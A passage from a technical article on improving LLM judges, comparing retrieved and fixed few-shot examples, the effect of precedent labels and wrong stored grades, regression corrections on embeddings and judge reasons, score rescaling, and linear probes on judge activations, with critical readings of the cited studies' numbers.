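Retrieved examples beat the fixed set for three of the nine judges and beat random examples for four. On average, they were 1.2 points below the fixed set and 0.4 points above random examples.

With 200 items, differences of this size are weak evidence that either method is better. Suppose two prompts lead a judge to different verdicts on *n* items, and either verdict is equally likely to be right each time. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of √*n*/200. If *n* is 20, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a gap has to reach about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The noise in F1 should be roughly as large as the noise in accuracy. The largest gap between retrieved and fixed examples, for o3-mini, was 4.3 points in favour of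 the fixed set. The post also doesn't report how many of the 200 items were used as the store of examples, and those items can't be used for testing.

Including examples at all made a bigger difference than whether they were retrieved or fixed, but it made some models worse. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini gained 4 to 9 points from one kind of example or another, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 9 to 13 points and GPT-4o mini lost 5 to 9. The two models that got worse are small and cheap, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly changed and o3-mini, another small model, was among those that gained the most. Es included no test that could show the cause.

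Es also had a coding agent rewrite the prompt using the graded examples. This produced the highest score for six judges, up to 98.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the two judges that did worse with examples did far worse with a rewritten prompt, with Flash-Lite scoring 56.6 and GPT-4o mini 51.4. The post doesn't say whether the agent had seen the test items, so the high scores also need confirmation.

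### How much any example adds

Other studies compared prompts with and without examples but didn't test retrieval, and their results vary widely. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), adding two fixed essays to the prompt, one with a low score and one with a high score, raised ChatGPT's correlations with two human raters from 0.36 and 0.39 to 0.65 and 0.59 on one writing task, and from 0.28 and 0.23 to 0.50 and 0.47 on another. Llama's prompt included only one essay because the model couldn't handle prompts long enough for two. Llama's correlations fell from about 0.80 to 0.70 on the first task and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 on the second.

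Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, found that giving judges a fixed set of labelled examples had almost no effect on how well they graded. Four OpenAI judges graded the feedback that AI tutors write on students' computing assignments, with and without the examples. The rubric had 16 dimensions, including how specific the feedback is and whether it contradicts the student's work. The examples covered the different values of each dimension and came with explanations. Average F1 was 0.742 either way, and kappa was 0.604 without examples and 0.603 with them.

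With examples, average kappa on the three dimensions about false or contradictory statements rose from 0.22 to 0.26, and o3-pro's rose from 0.31 to 0.43. The overall averages don't show this improvement. On the six dimensions about the quality of the content, kappa stayed close to zero (0.03 without examples, 0.02 with them).

When Qian and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 labelled items, its kappa on the content dimensions rose to 0.32. The human quality labels therefore held something a model could learn, but a few labelled examples in the prompt weren't enough to teach it. More examples might have worked better, though the researchers didn't test this.

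Lail and Markham tested the effect of adding one scored example to the prompt. For each RewardBench 2 item, they picked another item from the same category at random and included one of its responses with a score. The score came from a single call to the judge model, not from a person, so the example could help the judge use the scale more consistently but couldn't correct its standards.

With one call per response, adding a correct response as an example raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 72.4%, and adding a wrong one raised it to 73.8%. An example from a different category also gave 72.4%, so the topic did not explain the gain. The margin of error on the 71.7% was 2.1 points, so these gains are uncertain. Averaging eight samples without an example gave 81.5%, and adding any of the examples changed that by at most 0.2 points.

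### How an example changes a verdict

These results are easier to reconcile if examples can affect a judge model's grades in several ways. The simplest is by showing how the teacher uses the scale. Any graded answer gives some indication of what that teacher means by 70 out of 100. This would explain why random examples helped so much with student answers, where the prompt had no rubric. It also fits the result that an example from another category worked as well as one from the same category. An example has less to add when the rubric already describes each level.

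An example can also show where the boundary between two grades lies, as the hard negatives did in the classroom study.

The third possibility is that the judge copies the label of an example that resembles the item. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, designed an experiment that separates this effect from the others. Their models decided whether to approve refunds and similar requests under a written policy rather than grading text, but the task has the same parts as pass-or-fail grading, with rules, an item and three past cases with their recorded decisions.

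In one example, a customer asks for a refund on a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, after an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only below two hours of play and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The three past cases are near-copies of the request with a few details changed. When they were recorded as "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never approved the request in six attempts. When Yao and colleagues changed only those three decisions to "approve", it approved the request all six times.

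They repeated this with 65 requests under nine public policies, chosen because DeepSeek approved each of them on some attempts and denied it on others. These are the approval rates:

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserve approval | Past cases that deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Hidden | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decision from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 points on average, and by 32.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek shrank to 9 points and might be zero. A similarity search looks for near-copies of the request being judged, so retrieval probably increases copying, which is good if the stored labels are right.

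Even correct labels can mislead, because the facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often when shown past cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial, possibly because a customer who played for three hours looks worse next to three who each played for less than two. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests without any past cases and 44.1% with three correctly approved ones.

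The drop might have been justified if the requests really were weak. To check, Yao and colleagues had three people use the written policy to judge 40 of the requests. The drop was 24.6 points on requests these people would approve and 23.3 on those they would deny. The margins of error are wide, but the drop clearly also affected requests that deserved approval. By analogy, a judge whose prompt contains several excellent answers, all correctly marked as passes, might fail an answer that is only just good enough to pass.

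Most of this concerns borderline items. Changing the recorded decisions moved the approval rate by only 4 points on 72 requests from outside the selected group, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. That test used past cases from other requests, so the effect of near-copies on clear-cut items remains unknown. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced copying but didn't stop it. In a test with invented policies, the effect of the labels fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

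### Wrong grades in the store

Even when most stored grades are correct, the prompt for a judge that copies labels will often include a wrong one. If 10% of stored grades are wrong at random, five retrieved examples include at least one wrong grade with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Yao and colleagues measured the damage from wrong decisions in a store of 468 past cases under invented policies. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search picked three cases from the store, and nearly all of these were near-copies of the request. The researchers reversed 10%, 25% or 50% of the recorded decisions at random. In a harsher version, they reversed the decisions in the 10% or 25% of cases that the search ranked highest.

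The two middle columns below show how many percentage points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the wrong labels, compared with a clean store. The last column shows accuracy on 44 other requests whose answers follow directly from the rules, with a quarter of the labels wrong at random.

| What DeepSeek saw | 25% wrong at random | 25% wrong, highest-ranked cases | Accuracy on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
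| Cases with stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7% |
| The same, told to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| The same, majority of four calls | 17.6 | 43.1 | 97.7% |
| Cases with decisions hidden | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| Cases that DeepSeek had decided again | −2.0 | 4.9 | 97.0% |
| Cases that Claude Haiku 5.5 had decided again | 3.9 | 9.8 | 96.2% |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

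Voting did not help with the borderline requests, because a wrong label in the prompt affects all four calls in the same way. Telling the model to work out the past decisions for itself helped somewhat when the errors were random, but hardly at all when they were in the highest-ranked cases. Hiding the decisions worked well against random errors, but less well against errors in the highest-ranked cases.

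The most effective correction had a model decide each retrieved case again, without seeing the stored decision, and showed the new decision instead. However, it missed the target Yao and colleagues had set in advance, a reduction of at least 70% on a measure that also counts the checking model's own errors. The reductions were 31% to 50%, and the margins of error included zero. The figures in the table come from an analysis they added to the plan. DeepSeek had also confirmed many of the stored decisions when they built the store, which gives it an advantage as the checker.

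In the bottom row, DeepSeek had no past cases, so it couldn't have copied a wrong label, but its decisions still differed from the clean-store ones by 7.8 and 18.6 points. This is another limit of the measure, so small differences between the corrections mean little.

On the clear requests, which the rules settle, past cases helped even when a quarter of their labels were wrong. Accuracy was 94.7% with these cases and 89.4% without any, a difference of seven decisions out of 132.

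Re-deciding stored cases is less attractive for a judge than for a refund desk. People often build a store because they disagree with the judge, so replacing their grades with a model's may remove the corrections they wanted the judge to learn from. It is better to run the same check once over the whole store and have a person review the examples where the model disagrees with the stored grade.

### When retrieval is worth its cost

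An embedding search takes little compute, and grading a student answer with GPT-4o and five examples cost less than a cent. Retrieval mainly takes people's time, because someone has to grade enough outputs for the search to find close matches, and then update the grades as the standard changes. Retrieval also means that nobody has read the whole prompt before the judge uses it, whereas a person can check a fixed set of ten examples once and know which examples will be in every prompt.

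Retrieval is most likely to be worth this effort when the same question comes up often, people have already graded many answers to it, and no detailed rubric exists. This is the case for teachers marking a large class, or for a company whose customers keep asking the same few questions.

For most other uses, a thorough rubric with a small fixed set of examples is the better starting point. The set should include every grade and a few near misses. Mixing fixed and retrieved examples is also worth trying, since in the classroom study the model's grades matched human grades slightly better with five of each than with ten of either kind. If all the examples are retrieved, the program should control the mix of labels.

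Teams should test the options on their own judge, including a version with no examples, since small models sometimes grade worse with them. Adding a version with random examples takes little extra work and shows whether retrieval improves the grading. The test needs more items than most teams would expect. If two prompts lead to different verdicts on 10% of items, a 3-point difference in accuracy needs about 430 items to reach statistical significance, and detecting such a difference four times out of five takes about 870.

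## Can a regression on embeddings correct or replace the judge's score?

A regression on embeddings uses graded examples without putting them in the judge's prompt. It can replace the judge by predicting the grade from an embedding of the output alone, or correct the judge's score by combining it with an embedding of the judge's written reasons.

### Ridge regression

The regression is usually a small linear model. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Fitting the model means choosing weights that bring its predictions close to the human grades.

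An embedding may contain 4,096 numbers, and a team may have only a few hundred graded outputs. With more weights than examples, ordinary regression can usually reproduce every grade exactly, including the graders' slips, and then predict badly on anything new. Ridge regression discourages this by charging a price for large weights. It minimises

L(θ, c) = Σ (θ · *x* + *c* − *s*)² + γ|θ|²,

where the sum runs over the graded examples, *x* is an example's embedding, *s* is its human grade, θ holds the weights, *c* is the constant and γ sets the price.

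Suppose two outputs have one feature, with values 1 and −1, and their grades are 2 points above and 2 points below the average. Without a penalty, the weight is 2, which fits both grades exactly. The ridge weight is 4 / (2 + γ), so setting γ to 2 halves it to 1. A program typically chooses γ by cross-validation, keeping the value with the lowest error on examples left out of the fitting.

For pass-or-fail grades, logistic regression with the same penalty predicts the probability of a pass, 1 / (1 + e^−(θ · *x* + *c*)). *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) fits such a regression to the final layer of a small language model, so the regression is also a probe.

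### Grading without a judge

Researchers predicted grades from text embeddings before they used language models as judges. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) trained a small network to predict 1-to-5 satisfaction ratings from embeddings of the user's request and the system's reply.

Some evidence suggests that a linear model could work. *Beyond Labels* (2026) found that human ratings of how positive words are, and of how beautiful 21,979 landscape images are, rose roughly in a straight line along one direction in embedding space. But positivity and beauty are qualities of the whole item, while a grade often depends on a detail that hardly affects the embedding.

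The grades can come from a language model instead of people. *LCES* (2025) trained a scorer on essay embeddings using 5,000 comparisons made by a language model. This produces a copy of the judge that takes little compute to run, but it can't correct the judge's standards, because the judge supplied all the labels.

Few studies have compared a regression on output embeddings with a prompted judge using the same human grades. The nearest is a competition entry from 2023. Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023), in *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat*, built one system of each kind to rate chatbot replies for appropriateness, richness of content, grammar and relevance. These are the average Spearman correlations with human ratings:

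| System | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, open models | 0.081 |
| Small neural network on embeddings, open models | 0.174 |
| Retrieved examples, ChatGPT | 0.419 |
| Competition's baseline | 0.339 |

The network and the retrieval system drew on the same graded conversations, but the comparison is unfair in other ways. Only the retrieval system used ChatGPT, which was much better than the open models of the time. The open models often failed to reply with a readable score, and Plátek and colleagues replaced these models' grammar ratings with random numbers. The network was at a disadvantage because its training grades came from datasets with different scales (one ran from 0 to 2.2 instead of 1 to 5). It did well on the development data but poorly on the test data. It also used embeddings of the language model's short replies to a grading prompt, so even this study didn't test embeddings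 of the outputs alone.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *HUME* (2025) compared nine prompted language models with embedding models on text tasks that people had also done, such as classifying texts and ranking them by relevance. The best embedding models scored higher than the best prompted model, which averaged 76.1%, while people averaged 81.2%. None of those tasks involved grading a model's output. In Wang and colleagues' study of 450 programming responses, prompted large models agreed with human scores better than methods that measure how close an output's embeddings are to those of a reference answer. But these methods were not fitted to human grades, so a regression might have done better.

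It is therefore still unknown whether a regression on the outputs alone can match a good judge. Anyone who already has a few hundred graded outputs could test this with little effort.

### Adding the judge's reasons

There is better evidence for correcting a judge than for replacing one. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that language models are good at describing what is right or wrong with a text but bad at turning that description into a number. A frozen "base judge" writes its reasons and a score, and a regression then produces the final score.

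Their least-squares judge is a ridge regression with one extra input. If *e* is the judge's written reasons, φ(*e*) their embedding and *b* the judge's score, the corrected score is

f(*e*, *b*) = (φ(*e*) ⊕ *b*) · θ + *c*,

where ⊕ means that *b* is joined to the end of the embedding.

Take an embedding with only two numbers, (0.4, −0.2), and a judge's score of 7. If the fitted weights are (1.5, 2.0, 0.6) and the constant is 0.5, the corrected score is

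0.4 × 1.5 + (−0.2) × 2.0 + 7 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.6 − 0.4 + 4.2 + 0.5 = 4.9.

If the judge gave another output a 7, but the embedding of its reasons was (−0.4, 0.2), the same weights would produce a score of 4.5. The regression can therefore give different scores to two outputs that the judge scored equally, as long as the judge's reasons differed.

The regression takes the judge's score, *b*, as an input so that it can use that score alone if the embedding doesn't help. If the weights on the embedding are 0, the weight on the score is 1 and the constant is 0, the formula returns *b* unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the fitted regression is very likely to do at least as well as the base judge.

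However, the proof assumes no ridge penalty, and they use one. The penalty pulls every weight towards 0, including the weight on the judge's score, so a strong penalty moves the corrected score away from the judge's. When they tried very high values of γ, the corrected scores were worse than the originals. One remedy would be to predict the difference between the human grade and the judge's score, because shrinking those weights to 0 would leave the judge's score unchanged apart from an added constant.

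Three other versions handle different kinds of grade:

- The multinomial judge treats each score as a separate category. It needs the probability *p*ₛ that the base judge gives to each score *s*, and makes the new probability proportional to exp((φ(*e*) ⊕ log *p*ₛ) · θₛ + *c*ₛ).
- The Bradley-Terry-Luce judge, named after a standard model of choice, corrects a direct comparison of two answers. It is a logistic regression on the embedding of the judge's reasons and log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the base judge prefers the first answer.
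- The two-headed version has the base judge score each answer separately. It uses the difference between the two embeddings of reasons and sets *p* to *b*₁ / (*b*₁ + *b*₂), so scores of 4 and 2 give a *p* of two thirds.

### Results on human scores

Sahoo and colleagues tested these on four datasets with two small base judges, Llama 3.1 8B and the fine-tuned Prometheus 2 7B. They used a tenth of each training set to imitate a shortage of labels, and averaged the results over ten random draws.

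| Dataset | Task | Source of labels | Labels used | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize from Feedback | Score a summary, 1 to 7 | People | 859 | 6,310 |
| HelpSteer2 | Score helpfulness, 0 to 4 | People | 2,030 | 1,040 |
| Offset Bias | Pick the better answer | Planted errors | 680 | 1,700 |
| Nectar | Pick the better answer | GPT-4's rankings | 8,390 | 21,000 |

Only the first two contain human grades. On these, the least-squares judge greatly reduced the mean squared error and did better than fine-tuning the base judge on the same labels. The first three columns of numbers below are the published errors, and the last two are estimates of the errors that much simpler methods would have achieved.

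| Dataset and base judge | Base judge | Fine-tuned | Least-squares judge | Always the average grade | Judge's score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus | 6.35 | 3.62 | 2.63 | 2.87 | 2.58 |
| Summaries, Llama | 4.70 | 3.07 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.65 |
| Helpfulness, Prometheus | 2.23 | 2.13 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 2.19 | 2.16 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 1.48 |

The estimates follow from the published correlations and counts of human scores. Always predicting the average human score gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the human scores, *V*. If the judge's scores have a Pearson correlation of *r* with the human scores, the best linear rescaling of the judge's scores has a mean squared error of *V*(1 − *r*²). For Prometheus on summaries, that is 2.87 × (1 − 0.317²), or 2.58. Both estimates are slightly too low because they assume a fit to the test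 items themselves, but this should matter little with only one or two numbers to fit.

Always giving the average grade would have achieved 93% of the improvement over Prometheus on summaries. Rescaling the scores without using the judge's reasons would have done about as well as the full regression. On helpfulness, the reasons did help somewhat, with errors 4% to 8% lower than rescaling alone should give. Sahoo and colleagues included neither baseline, and their large headline gains mostly reflect how badly the two base judges used the scale. On summaries, Prometheus almost never gave a 5 or a 6, which were among the most common human scores.

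The multinomial judge looks weaker still. With Prometheus, it raised accuracy from 16.8% to 22.9% on summaries and from 35.5% to 41.6% on helpfulness. Always predicting the top score would have been right 24.7% of the time on summaries and 41.6% on helpfulness.

### Results on pairs

The other two datasets test choices between two answers, and the table gives accuracy. The base judge scores each answer separately in the first column and compares the two directly in the second.

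| Dataset and base judge | Scored separately | Compared directly | Corrected comparison | Two-headed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset Bias, Prometheus | 64.8% | 53.5% | 60.5% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| Offset Bias, Llama | 61.5% | 53.1% | 63.6% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| Nectar, Prometheus | 62.5% | 70.7% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Nectar, Llama | 64.2% | 71.0% | 69.4% | 63.5% | 77.0% |

A correction of scale can't explain the large gains on Offset Bias, because rescaling two scores in the same way doesn't change which is higher. The judge's reasons must have contained useful information that its scores left out. With the two-headed correction, an 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 80.2% when it scored the answers separately.

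But the labels on Offset Bias are synthetic. Each pair has a good answer and a fluent one with a serious error planted in it, such as drifting off topic. The regression may have learned which remarks in the judge's reasons tend to accompany planted errors, and people's preferences may depend on other things. The labels on Nectar come from GPT-4, so success there means agreeing with GPT-4.

The Nectar results also show that a correction can make a judge less accurate, even when it could have reproduced the judge's own verdicts. The corrected comparison was 1.6 points less accurate than the base judge with both models. The two-headed judge with Llama was 7.5 points less accurate than Llama's direct comparisons.

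### How many labels it takes

With only 1% of the training data (68 labels for Offset Bias and 86 for summaries), the best corrected judges still beat their base judges. Fine-tuning catches up with more labels. On Offset Bias, the two-headed judge was more accurate than fine-tuning up to about 680 labels. On summaries, the least-squares judge had the lower squared error until all 8,590 labels were used. Fine-tuning can make more use of a large training set because it adjusts billions of weights, while a regression has a few thousand.

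The regression also needs little compute. For summaries, computing the embeddings and fitting the regression took less than a minute on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took 14 minutes. At grading time, the regression added about 25% to the compute needed to run the judge.

The embeddings in these tests came from the base judge's final layer, which providers of closed models don't normally reveal. An ordinary small embedding model worked about as well for scores and slightly worse for pairs, so the method can also be used with a closed judge that writes out its reasons.

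### Correcting the score alone

Much of the improvement on human scores came from rescaling, which doesn't require embeddings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections that don't use embeddings on five datasets with five-point scales. The judges included GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K3.

The favoured method, quantile matching, replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. For example, if 40% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, a 4 is replaced with the human score at the 40th percentile. That human score is 3 if people give 25% of outputs a 2 or lower and 45% a 3 or lower. Quantile matching cut the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 of a point.

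The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Quantile matching preserves the order of the scores, so it couldn't have changed the correlation, and the more flexible methods didn't improve the order either. Such corrections are useful for estimating the average quality of a chatbot's replies, but they don't help find the worst ones.

The same caution applies to the finding by Subasic and colleagues that correction closed 84% of the gap in error between the small GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5. Correction brought the small judge's typical error close to GPT-5's but didn't make the judge any better at telling good outputs from bad.

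A correction of this kind needs some labels, but not many. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the benefit of a linear rescaling was too variable to distinguish from zero with fewer than about 40 graded items. The paper recommends putting the items in the judge's prompt instead when there are so few. Subasic and colleagues found that ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. More flexible corrections can benefit from more labels. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), with 100 labels a linear correction was at least as good as a flexible one, but with 1,500 the flexible one was better on every measure.

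If the judge reports probabilities, a regression can use them too. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that a logistic regression on these probabilities, fitted to a small number of human labels, was more accurate than the raw judge on every dataset.

These corrections assume that the judge errs in the same direction from one item to the next, as lenient judges often do. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the lenient judges scored model-written solutions 6 to 18 points higher than the human graders did, and subtracting a constant would remove much of that gap. On BiGGen Bench, however, where every item has its own rubric, none of the 17 methods worked as well as on the other datasets. A separate correction for each rubric is safer than one for everything, but it may still fail on new kinds of output.

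### Fitting the taste of one grader

Human graders also differ from one another, so a correction fitted to their average may suit none of them. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the quantitative judges, fitted a correction to each person. It asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about a conversation with a technical-support chatbot, such as whether the chatbot was concise and cited suitable sources. A small neural network took the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to every possible answer and predicted how satisfied a particular annotator would be, from 1 to 4. Each of the network's weights was the sum of a part shared by all annotators and a part specific to one, so the network could learn from everyone while adapting to each person.

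The network learned from 741 ratings of artificial conversations by 24 annotators, then predicted ratings of 223 real ones with a root mean square error of 0.42. Asking GPT-3.5 directly about satisfaction gave an error of 0.90, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. A correction that used only the answer to the satisfaction question reached 0.78, so most of the improvement came from the other eight questions.

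Hashemi and colleagues say the network explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction. This is hard to reconcile with its correlations of 0.40 on the artificial conversations and about 0.35 on the real ones. A correlation of 0.40 explains at most 16% of the variance, and with ratings this spread out it should leave an error of at least 0.75. The figures would be compatible if the correlations were computed separately for each annotator. In that case, much of the fall in error would come from learning how generously each annotator rates. Removing the personal weights did raise the error from 0.42 to 0.60, more than removing any other part of the method.

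### What the judge never noticed

A regression on the judge's reasons and score has no other information about the output. Suppose two replies recommend a medicine, one at ten times the safe dose, and the judge misses the error and gives both the same praise and score. The embeddings are then identical too, so the corrected scores will be the same whatever the regression's weights. With more labels, the regression can learn that this kind of praise is often undeserved and lower both scores, but it still can't distinguish the dangerous reply from the safe one.

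Correction can't give a small judge all the advantages of a more capable one. On summaries, Llama 3.1 70B's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, compared with 0.29 for the better of the two least-squares judges, although its squared error (5.14) was higher than that of the corrected small judges. By the same arithmetic as before, rescaling its scores would reduce its error to about 2.3, lower than any small judge achieved. On helpfulness, rescaling would only match the small judges' error, at about 1.44.

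Hashemi and colleagues measured how much the predictions would improve with better answers to the rubric's questions. On the artificial conversations, adding the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.61. Using other annotators' answers instead, adjusted to that annotator's use of the scale, raised it to 0.48. Better reading of the conversation would therefore improve the predictions, but much of the remaining gap comes from personal opinion, which isn't in the text.

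They also suggest giving the network an embedding of the whole text alongside the judge's answers. That would let the regression use features of the output that the judge didn't mention, such as topic or style. It probably wouldn't help with the wrong dose, since two replies that differ in one digit have nearly the same embedding.

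## Do a judge's internal activations hold more than its written score?

A judge model computes far more than it writes, so its activations may contain traces of an error that its written reasons and score omit. A probe is meant to predict a grade from some of those activations.

### From activation to grade

A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. A probe on a judge model usually takes the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes the score. The later layers use this vector to choose the score, so it should contain any assessment the model has already made.

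A linear probe can be the same logistic regression that predicts pass-or-fail grades from embeddings, but with the activation *z* as its input. It turns this sum, with weights *w* and a constant *c*, into the probability that the output is good:

g(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *c*.

Training adjusts *w* and *c* to reduce the average loss, log(1 + e^g) − *y*g, over labelled outputs, where *y* is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. If g is 2, the predicted probability that the output is good is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the output is good and 2.13 if it is bad.

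This works only if the model represents quality roughly as a direction in the space of activations. *Activations as Features* (2025), a study of essay scoring, describes this as a hope. It also notes that much research trains a separate probe for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), or 1,024 probes for Llama 2 7B. Some of these will fit a small set of labels by luck, so choosing among them requires separate data.

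Probing requires access to the model's weights, or at least to software that exposes its activations. Most providers of commercial judges return only text and sometimes a few token probabilities, so the research uses open-weight models, mostly small ones.

### Written scores, probabilities and probes

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared probes with written scores in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They first had 12 judges score the same answers ten times each, and even the most consistent judge gave its most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Ties were also frequent, with Llama 70B giving both answers in a pair the same score 27% of the time on a ten-point scale.

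They then compared four ways of getting a score from a judge:

- The judge writes feedback and then a score from 1 to 10.
- A program computes the probability-weighted score.
- A program takes the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good.
- A linear probe predicts whether the answer is good from the activation just before the rating.

Some probes were trained on pairs of answers from Tülu, a public collection, with labels based on GPT-4's preferences. Others were trained on ungraded answers, with those from stronger models labelled good and those from weaker models labelled bad.

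The pairwise figures below are average accuracies over ten benchmarks, with tied scores broken at random. The single-rating figures are average Pearson correlations with ratings by people or GPT-4. The probes are the ones trained on Tülu.

| Test | Judge | Written score | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Pairs | Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
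| Pairs | Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | Failed | Failed | 73% |
| Single ratings | Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Single ratings | Qwen3 14B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Single ratings | Prometheus 2 7B | 0.36 | Failed | 0.03 | 0.40 |

On pairs, the probes beat the written scores by 4 to 7 points. But for Phi-4 and Qwen3, one of the two methods based on output probabilities did just as well without any training. For those models, the output still contained the information missing from the written score, and much of the loss probably came from rounding to a whole number. Prometheus was the only model for which a probe provided something the output couldn't, because this fine-tuned judge didn't follow the prompts for the other two methods. Probes did work with all three models, though, whereas weighting made Qwen3 much worse.

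(The ten-point prompt printed in the paper twice asks for an integer from 1 to 5. The judges' average scores were often above 7, so either they ignored this or the mistake is only in the paper.)

On single ratings, the probes were less accurate than written scores for Phi-4 and Qwen3. For Prometheus, the two methods were about equal on the six benchmarks included in both averages. Its probes have a higher average only because that average includes a seventh benchmark, which is missing from the written-score average. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training a probe to separate good from bad pushes its scores towards the extremes, which weakens their linear correlation with a five-point rating.

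That explanation is plausible, because rank correlation ignores such stretching, and the probes trained on Tülu did better than written scores on that measure. In this test, GPT-5 mini ranked 22 models' answers to 1,000 prompts. The probes' correlations with its rankings were 0.43 for Phi-4 and 0.46 for Qwen3, compared with 0.38 and 0.40 for written scores.

The probes trained on strong and weak models' answers reached only 0.33 and 0.37 on the same test. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the Tülu probes benefited because the test prompts came from the same collection as their training prompts. But according to their appendix, the strong and weak models also answered Tülu prompts, so the labels are a more likely cause. The Tülu probes had learned GPT-4's preferences, which may resemble GPT-5 mini's, while the other probes had learned which models tend to write better answers.

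### One direction behind several answer formats

A judge's verdict can change when the prompt asks for it in a different format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open-weight models. The models judged grammar, logical consistency, the similarity of two sentences, the sentiment of reviews, and the helpfulness of replies from RewardBench.

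Feldhus and colleagues paired items that deserved opposite ratings and estimated which internal connections produced the difference between a model's two ratings. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of that difference. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, contributed both when the model gave a rating from 1 to 5 and when it chose a label such as "yes" or "no". Others, near the end, contributed to only one of these formats. They conclude that the model computes one judgment, then turns it into a number or a word in separate, fragile final stages.

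A direction found in a judge's activations on one task can change its ratings on another. The direction tested was the average difference in activations between well-rated and badly rated sentences on a grammar task. Adding twice this difference to Qwen2.5 7B's activations while it rated logical consistency raised its average rating from 2.75 to 4.94. In tests on Gemma 3 12B, random changes of the same size lowered ratings.

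The direction might only make the model write a high number, though. When Feldhus and colleagues took the direction from yes-or-no prompts and applied it to ratings, it didn't raise the ratings in four of the five models and had only a small effect in the fifth. They attribute this to the final stages, but we would also expect this result if the direction mainly controlled the choice of number.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a model uses the same judgment for scores and yes-or-no verdicts. They copied a larger set of activations from a prompt the model had answered with a 5 into a yes-or-no prompt for an item that deserved "no". In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed at least 99% of verdicts to the positive label on four of the five tasks. In the other four models, it changed most verdicts in only 2 of 19 tests. The evidence for a shared judgment is therefore strong for Qwen2.5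 7B and patchy for the other models.

Feldhus and colleagues also used a single direction as a judge. They trained it so that swapping an item's position along that direction for another item's would also swap the model's rating. The training target was the model's own rating, so this needed no human scores, although labels had determined which items formed a pair. They compared the direction with a ridge-regression probe trained on human labels. These are the Spearman correlations on about 200 RewardBench items:

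| Judge | Written score | Weighted score | Trained probe | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.327 | 0.367 | 0.291 | 0.338 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.276 | 0.241 | 0.320 | 0.298 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.422 | 0.432 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.413 | 0.418 | 0.398 | 0.345 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 | 0.542 | 0.487 | 0.537 |

The single direction beat the probe for three of the five judges, each time by about 0.05. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the probe had thousands of weights and very few labels. With 200 items, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so some of these gaps could also be due to chance. The weighted score, which needs neither labels nor access to activations, was best for four of the five judges.

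On sentence similarity, where up to 500 items were available, the trained probe was best for four judges. Llama's correlation was 0.707 for the written score, 0.768 for the weighted score and 0.887 for the probe. The probe's gain over both output scores is large, but it had also learned from this dataset's labels how the annotators used the similarity scale.

### Shifting activations to match human ratings

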